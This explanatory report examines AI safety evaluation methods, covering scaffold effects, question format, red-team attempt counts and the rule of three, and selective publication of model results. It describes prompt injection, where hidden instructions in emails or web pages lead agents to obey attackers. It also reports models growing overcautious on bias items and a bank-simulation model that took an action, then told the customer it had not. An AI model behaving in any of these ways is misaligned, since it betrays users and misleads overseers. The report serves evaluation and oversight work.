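He tested six leading models of early 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The 2,617 test items came from four benchmarks.

- BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias. The model reads a short passage about two people and says which of them a description fits. In half the items the passage does not say, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.
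- TruthfulQA (817 items) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy benchmark (500 items) presents a user with strong views and asks for an opinion. The safe answer is the one that resists the pressure to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined (500 items), mix 125 dangerous requests that a model should refuse with 375 harmless ones that it should answer.

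All but the last are multiple choice. Each model answered every item directly and in three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator and a notepad, for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, looking for bias, flattery and other faults. The first copy may then revise it once.
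- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate copies answer them, and a final copy combines the results.

This gave 62,808 runs. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because a provider had supplied an older Gemini model for the sycophancy items, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Gringras therefore set a margin of two percentage points in advance. He called two results equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference fell within that margin. With so many runs, two results can count as equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points (interval 0.3 to 1.2), which is probably a real but very small effect.

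### Averages that hide opposite effects

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds were equivalent to direct use. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points to 68.6%, which amounts to one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The table breaks these averages down by benchmark, counting only items with a usable answer in both conditions.

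| Change from direct use, in percentage points | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve differences pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless on average because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of its loss on BBQ.

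That BBQ loss came from items where the passage did contain the answer. Accuracy on them fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the unanswerable items rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A follow-up test suggests the models became too cautious. When Gringras told them to check hard for bias, they answered that it was impossible to tell in 31.6% of the answerable cases, up from 9.4%. A reader worried about prejudice might not call this a loss of safety.

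Map-reduce also affected the models differently. It lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek by about 15 points each, while Llama 4 and Gemini gained slightly. On the sycophancy items, the rate at which Opus resisted the user's view fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% in direct use to 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4's rate rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models with valid sycophancy results changed by only 0.4 points.

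The sub-questions may explain some of this. Final answers agreed with the user more often when a sub-question had repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions repeated them for half the items, and Llama 4's for a quarter. But Gringras looked for this pattern after the fact, and it does not establish a cause.

The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold for only 0.5%. The scaffold's share is an average, however, and its effect in a single case can be large. DeepSeek scored 47.5 points higher on TruthfulQA with the multi-agent scaffold than with map-reduce.

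### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Gringras recorded what each copy of the model received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions came with answer options, and the final copy always received them. But only 8 of the 423 sub-questions included any options.

In an invented example, a passage describes an older and a younger colleague learning a new computer program, without saying who struggled. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "cannot be determined". A copy that receives only the question "Who struggled with the program?" doesn't get the third option, and it may guess the older colleague. The final copy receives the options again, along with that guess.

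Map-reduce therefore changed the test as well as the system. In direct use, the benchmark measures whether a model picks the safe answer from a list. With map-reduce, the model mostly answers open questions, but the software still scores the result as multiple choice.

To estimate how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to every copy and reran 200 items on five models. Together the models had given 854 safe answers out of 1,000 in direct use and 681 with map-reduce. With the options restored they gave 784, so about 60% of the loss disappeared. Opus recovered 91% of its loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also told the copies to consider the options, which may itself have helped.

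The 7.3-point fall is correct for these benchmarks, but a company whose customers never send multiple-choice questions should not expect a fall of that size in practice.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Gringras then compared the two formats directly, giving five models 220 items both with and without the answer options.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
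| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU, general knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Measured safety was about 5 to 20 points higher with open-ended questions than with multiple choice. The format also changed which model came first. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% with open-ended questions.

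Part of the gap may come from how the answers were graded. Software read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another AI model graded the open-ended answers and may have been lenient. Gringras points out in the blog post that a generally lenient grader should have raised the MMLU score too, but that score fell. This is some evidence against general leniency, but the grader had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on some and strict on others. Having people grade the answers without knowing their source would be a better check.

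The BBQ gap also changed between versions of the work. The blog post reported a gap of 16.2 points, based on a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The current paper reports that score as 94.3%, which reduces the gap to 4.8 points. The sycophancy gap stayed at 19.6 points.

Question format also affects whether models refuse dangerous questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they usually refused the open-ended version. The choice of a letter formed quickly in the middle layers, whereas a refusal built up gradually. In one model, disabling the components that select the letter made signs of refusal reappear. A multiple-choice score on such questions therefore shows what a model knows, but is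 little evidence of whether it would refuse to share it.

### Every reasonable analysis at once

A specification curve makes it harder to report only the most favourable analysis. The researcher re-runs the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and shows all the results in order of size.

Gringras's main curve covered every combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers (counting them as unsafe or leaving them out), 18 in all. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. In a larger set of 384 combinations, 256 included map-reduce, and 249 of those showed a loss of safety.

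The multi-agent result was much less stable. The main analysis showed a small loss, but 74.2% of the combinations in the larger set showed a significant improvement, so someone free to choose one analysis could have reported either result.

A curve covers only the choices its author includes. Some of Gringras's 18 combinations left out the sycophancy items, or XSTest and OR-Bench, but none left out TruthfulQA, where map-reduce did worst. Going by the results for each benchmark, leaving out TruthfulQA would shrink the average loss from 7.3 points to less than two.

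The method of recognising a refusal mattered even more for some findings. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras used a common shortcut, searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This departed from his registered plan, and he later switched to the AI judge he had originally specified. The two methods often disagreed, and keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, it put the share of intermediate answers that leaked information at 39.3%, while the judge put it at 4.4%. Models in scaffolds tend to explain their refusals at length, and keyword scoring wrongly counts these explanations as partial compliance. The fifth finding, that map-reduce made models refuse fewer harmless requests, appeared under both methods.

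A specification curve won't reveal an ordinary software bug. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolds, Gringras's software sometimes read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which contributed to a 48-point gap between two products. He found the error by reading the raw answers, and the gap shrank to 15 points once he fixed it.

### Limits of the experiment

Gringras tested for bias, flattery, misconceptions and excessive refusals, which are stand-ins for the dangers that worry people most. He did not test help with weapons, hacking or deception, so we cannot assume his figures apply to those dangers. His scaffolds were also basic, with no web search or outside tools.

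He built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and small decisions along the way may have favored that model. When Opus is excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers measured safety, by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant.

The registered plan changed too. Gringras's first set of "sycophancy" items actually tested factual knowledge about AI. He replaced it after early data collection and covered the new items in an addendum, so the striking results for Opus and Llama 4 come from a benchmark outside the original plan. He also added Mistral's model later, and a configuration error halved the planned length limit for answers in scaffolds. The blog post describes the format comparison as preregistered, but the paper now calls it exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection.

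Gringras declares these changes in the paper, so they would count as correctly reported under the rules the COMPare team applied to drug trials. He also reports his failed predictions. He had expected scaffolds to make no difference on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce had its largest effect.

### Figures a developer could choose

The results show how much a company could improve its reported scores by choosing which tests to include, though nothing in the experiment suggests that any company picked its tests to look good. Anthropic could publish Opus's open-ended sycophancy score of 75.0% and leave out the multiple-choice score of 42.1%. OpenAI could publish only the multiple-choice results and say that GPT-5.2 came first. Meta could report Llama 4's sycophancy score with map-reduce, which is nearly three times its score in direct use.

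Companies that sell scaffolds could be similarly selective. The maker of a multi-agent product could report 98.6% on BBQ's unanswerable items and omit the 17-point fall on the others. The maker of a map-reduce product could test only refusals, where its scaffold improved the score. All these figures would be accurate, but incomplete unless the report also stated the format, the scaffold and the items left out. Gringras writes in the blog post that no major model card he had reviewed stated the question format, though he does not say how many he reviewed.

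Averaging the results across benchmarks and scaffolds into one score would not solve the problem. Gringras estimated how reliably such an average would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to support a decision about releasing a model.

### Later studies of scaffolds

The closest follow-up is *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which also had a registered plan. It tested four open-weight models in five scaffolds on 156 customer cases at a simulated bank. The scaffold made little difference on average, with the share of cases handled correctly ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. But one Qwen model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, which moved it from last place to first, while one DeepSeek model barely changed. The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently was not statistically significant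 (p = 0.07), so the study supports Gringras's finding only weakly.

In one contrary result, a scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviewed each action cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the models more likely to refuse permitted requests. In Huyut's first pilot, every scaffold scored at least 97.3%, so the main experiment used harder cases.

Studies of models' capabilities rather than their safety also give mixed results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the scaffold changed success rates by at most 8 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed when the scaffold changed. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 means complete agreement.

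Some studies found much larger safety effects than Gringras's averages. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on the same model succeeded more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson put harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside scientific agents. With plain requests, some agents made the older GPT-5.2 far more likely to comply, while others hardly changed how often it did. The newer GPT-6-Luna behaved almost the same with every agent. By contrast, Huyut cites a study of coding agents that found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three scaffolds.

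Real tools may account for some of the larger effects, because a model that can act has more ways to do harm than one that only answers. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The versions with tools also named specific tools to use, so the wording may have contributed. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in six leading models. In that study, the wording of the operator's standing instructions changed results by 21 to 57 points.

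A safety score can depend as much on which records the tester reads as on what the model does. In 26% of the violations at Huyut's simulated bank, the model took an action and then told the customer it had not. A tester who read only the conversation would have recorded these as correct refusals.

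## How many attempts a red-team result counts

Gringras ran each question once in each condition, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. In red-teaming, a developer tries to find weaknesses before real attackers do by paying or inviting people to make its system misbehave. Some red teams only look for examples of bad behaviour, but others report a success rate, which depends heavily on how many attempts they allow.

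Much recent red-teaming concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then obey the attacker instead of its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition to find such attacks. The researchers came from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, and government institutes in the UK and the US.

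### One attempt and many

In a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers targeting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Some increase is inevitable. By the same calculation that turned a weekly share of ChatGPT users into a yearly one, k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p have this chance of at least one success:

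1 − (1 − p)^k

The table compares this formula with published results. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for a model operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. The last three rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and use a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
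|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The formula is too high in every row. For Opus 4.5 it is nearly right at ten attempts and far off at 100.

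The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in half of the test scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts success in 40% of scenarios after ten attempts and in 99% after 100. The true figures are 33% and 50%, because attempts in the other half never succeed, however often they are repeated.

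Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Only 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed in about nine scenarios. Readers can see this concentration because Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which any did. A company that published only one figure could choose between 0.54% of attempts and 7.1% of scenarios.

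Attempts can also depend on one another because attackers learn from their failures. This raises the success rate, so the formula's estimate would be too low. In these results, differences between scenarios seem to have mattered more.

### Comparing figures with different counts

Attackers succeeded about six times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 4.8 after one attempt, and nearly four times as often after 15. But if OpenAI published only Sol's single-attempt figure, 3.1%, and Anthropic published only Opus 4.8's 15-attempt figure, 5.5%, a buyer would conclude that Sol was safer.

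Companies report results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how attackers' success against Opus 4.8 rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of known attacks. Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

Researchers also make the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers sampled 392 answers to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but sampled only one answer with the older method. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once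 in 392 independent tries, so we can learn little from the comparison about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. On the newer benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested rivals' models through their public services, which "may or may not" include additional safeguards. If the services did, the comparison was unfair to Anthropic.

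Whether a safeguard appears to help can depend on whether a report counts attempts or scenarios. In coding tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's filters, which inspect material before the model acts on it, reduced the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be due to chance, but a company could cite the drop in successful attempts as progress and leave out the rise in scenarios.

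Changing the benchmark can also prevent comparison over time. Anthropic retired the older Gray Swan test because recent Claude models scored at or near the best possible result, so the test could barely distinguish between them. The replacement gives results for up to 15 attempts instead of 100. The change is reasonable, but the difference between Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% is not a measure of improvement, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed.

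### A result of zero

The best possible result is that no attack succeeds, but this does not mean that none ever will. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

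Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to hijack an email assistant and all of them fail. The attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 1%. If the assistant has 10 million users and each receives one malicious email a year, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 successful attacks a year. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the upper limit to 100 successful attacks a year, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

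Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on this result.

Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.23%. But attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count scenarios. The limit is then 2.3%, meaning that attacks might succeed within ten attempts in up to one in 43 similar scenarios. Opus 4.8 had failed in one of the 129 scenarios, which gives a limit of 3.6%, so the drop from one failed scenario to none is weak evidence of progress. The results without safeguards are much stronger evidence, because attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 but only 11 against Opus 5 when both models used extended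 thinking.

Many failed attempts can also mislead if the attackers are unskilled or face only one target. In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge to make an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed, which by the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05%. Yet in the screen-based test, attackers with 200 attempts had succeeded against the same model 78.6% of the time. Willison thought the challenge showed real progress but warned that it did not guarantee that the model would resist a more sophisticated attacker.

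### Three conditions for a safety claim

The rule of three deals only with sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing a conclusion about real use from a test:

- The test has enough trials to separate a real effect from chance.
- Its prompts represent those the system will meet in use.
- Good results carry over to new wordings and new kinds of attack, so that a model cannot pass merely by recognising familiar prompts.

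On the second condition, Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Some of this difference is expected, because the benchmarks are supposed to consist of attacks and most real messages are not attacks. Kaur acknowledges this and adds that there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with instead.

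For the first condition, Kaur calculates how many clean, independent trials a developer needs before making various claims. The number depends on how common the harm would be in an unsafe model. "Tenfold evidence" in the table means that a clean result is ten times as likely if the model fails at half the stated rate as if it fails at the full rate.

| Claim | Harm in 1 of 100 trials | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 100,000 |
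|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Twofold evidence of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model this unsafe passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Tenfold evidence | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold evidence | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the prompts are independent, a model that would commit a harm once in 100 trials has about a 0.5% chance of passing them all. For a harm at one in 1,000, that chance is 59%. A developer worried about a harm at one in 10,000 can conclude from a clean result only that the rate is below about one in 174, with 95% confidence.

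Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most a developer could feasibly run. On that assumption, no clean benchmark gives even twofold evidence about harms rarer than about one in 72,000, so developers need some other kind of evidence for those harms. Kaur does not say which harms are that rare, because the rates for help with biological or nuclear weapons, for example, are disputed and mostly unmeasured. The exact thresholds also depend on comparing a given rate of harm with half that rate. Comparing it with a model that never fails would roughly halve the trials needed for the same strength of evidence, but a benchmark of 520 prompts would still be far too small for the rarest harms.

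Kaur also argues that benchmarks shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because it depends on the failure rate being tested. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so even one failure would suggest a lower rate, and no failures would suggest it more strongly. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials, the two results support opposite conclusions, and one failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as none.

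### What counts as a trial

These calculations need independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial. Benchmark prompts also often come in families with similar wording. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

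Kaur notes that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what a user would experience.

A clean result also means little if the attackers could not have broken an unsafe model either. Kaur wants testers to try their methods on a model known to be vulnerable and report how often they succeed. The Opus 5 browser test partly does this, since many attacks in the same test succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. However, Anthropic does not say whether the attackers tuned their attacks to get past the safeguards that stopped them.

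Kaur proposes four reforms. Developers would register the harms, detectable rates, sampling method and decision rules before deciding whether to release a model. They would report the trial unit, exact counts and upper limit for each category of harm, along with the strongest claim that the result supports. Independent bodies would keep some test prompts secret, and independent evaluators would judge whether the test design was good enough to support the claim. The second reform would take the least work, because developers already have most of the numbers. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. The Opus 5 card does better, giving counts of scenarios beside its percentages.

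### The case for simple figures

Repeated attempts are expensive. The coding test of Opus 5 took 8,000 attempts for each configuration of the model, while a single-attempt version would take 40. A smaller company may have to choose between testing many scenarios once and testing a few many times. Testing many scenarios once is often the better use of a fixed budget, because repeated attempts in one scenario provide little information about the others.

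Single-attempt results are also easier to compare across laboratories. One attempt means much the same anywhere if the attacks are the same, whereas the result of 200 attempts depends on how quickly the attacker learns. However, a fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

Anthropic also points out that its tests with many attempts deliberately favor the attacker. Real attackers usually do not know the target's exact setup, and each failure makes them more likely to be noticed. The 200-attempt figure exaggerates the danger from an attacker who can try only once or twice.

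But the same system card notes that one malicious web page can reach every agent that reads it. If a million Opus 5 agents without safeguards each encountered one attack of the benchmark's average strength, about 2,000 attacks would succeed at the 0.2% rate. For attacks spread this widely, the single-attempt rate is the right one to estimate the number of victims, though it looks negligible unless the number of agents exposed is also given. The rate after many attempts matters more to a bank or government office targeted by a determined attacker.

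A company that has made 200 attempts in each scenario can publish both the success rate for a single attempt and the share of scenarios where at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, without more testing. If it has made only one attempt in each scenario, it can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

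## Which model versions and test results companies publish

A company usually builds several versions of a model before release and runs more tests than it publishes. It then chooses which version to enter in a test and which results to publish. Having more attempts gives it a better chance of a good score, just as it gives attackers a better chance of success.

The best-documented example of selection involves Meta's Llama 4 and a ranking of how much people like chatbots' answers. The ranking measures capability and has little to do with safety. But the case shows selection more clearly than any safety case does, because outsiders could watch the entries on a public website, and they can't watch a company's internal safety tests in the same way.

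### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model, and beating a strong model raises the score more than beating a weak one.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A ranking of AI models listed Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version ranked was not the one Meta released. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first reported the ranking as Maverick's own, then added that he had missed a phrase in Meta's announcement, where Meta attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version".

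LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Users soon noticed that the downloadable version lacked this style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. AiNews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that LMArena also ranked the downloadable version, which came well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

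Meta had entered the model under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta told journalists that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta had therefore disclosed the scope of its score, but so briefly that an experienced reader missed it.

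### Meta's 27 private entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers could enter unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names, see how each one scored, and make public only the one they preferred. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena. The paper counted 27 private entries from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's were all in the run-up to Llama 4, and it had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

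The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation, in which the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the family's average of 1,200. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which doesn't fit the fuller account. They also entered two real versions of a Cohere model, both candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

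LMArena rejected much of this criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle. It added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though the critics' own experiment accounts for some of the nine. By LMArena's analysis, testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

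A developer who picks the best of several entries benefits partly from luck, as a company does when it reports its lowest month, and partly from real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena's estimate of 11 points covers only luck, while the simulation's estimate of 50 points covers both.

The gain from picking the best score depends on how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. For the best of 50, the multiple is 2.25, and a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. LMArena fairly complained that the critics had chosen their spread arbitrarily. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two candidates only weakly supports the larger standard deviation, because luck could explain much of it.

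Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. LMArena says the rest reflects real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good answer if the developer then releases the winning version, but Meta released a different one. More votes for the experimental version could not have shown how well the downloadable one would do.

The critics wanted LMArena to publish every entry's score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Publishing every score would help more, because readers who can see all 27 scores can account for the selection themselves.

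### The count of 857 Chinese releases

Outsiders often can't find any safety test results for a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that the firm could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models had one at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

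The 3.6% figure depends on what counts as a release. An average of 95 models per company must include many minor variants, and each counts as much as a new flagship model. The period also begins before ChatGPT's release. A count limited to each company's most capable models since 2024 would better reflect current practice and could give a quite different result.

The figure also can't show how far Chinese companies lag behind, because there is no matching count for US developers. In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek's R1 or Zhipu's GLM-4, but it also found none for Grok 3, from the American company xAI. It listed 36 pages on such dangers in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

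SemiAnalysis acknowledges that a company that publishes nothing may still have tested its model. Other organisations also test Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that a Chinese state-linked institute has run since 2024 with help from an industry alliance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US models in the comparison, but the model seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Such tests can partly replace a developer's own report, but only for the models the testers choose.

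### Previews, "not a frontier model" and Pro settings

American developers publish more, but their reports on important models have sometimes been late or missing. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the best existing models. OpenAI had also published the model card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

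Google published a six-page card three weeks after the launch. The company called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google regarded the release as a "preview" and said a fuller report would come with the final version. But people could already use the preview through two Google products, and Google was offering it widely to American college students. Readers can learn little about how many people are exposed to a model from a label like "preview", which describes the developer's schedule.

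Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. The Future of Life Institute later reviewed a longer, 17-page model card for the preview, about half of it on dangerous capabilities. Google therefore did publish much of the evidence, but only after people had started using the model.

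OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Yet it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks, though below OpenAI's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan note that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 was above that limit.

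When CyberScoop asked about this, OpenAI cited its policy of focusing on releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that no existing report covers. Putting less work into weaker models is sensible, but OpenAI could easily have explained in a paragraph why GPT-4.1 had no such chance.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, and adds that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro. *GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the next model, explains that Pro is the same model with a setting that does more computation in parallel. OpenAI therefore generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies"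 for Pro, but now tests Pro separately when it thinks the setting could materially change the risk.

OpenAI's argument is weaker for dangerous skills than for the model's willingness to refuse. If a model solves a difficult hacking task in 10% of independent attempts, at least one of eight parallel attempts will succeed 57% of the time. If the software can recognise the successful attempt, the score rises from 10% to 57%, so the ordinary model's result badly understates what Pro can do.

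Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, Google relied on tests for dangerous capabilities in the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the company's critical levels. This is safer than applying a weaker model's results to a stronger one, because if the stronger model is below a danger threshold, the weaker one probably is too.

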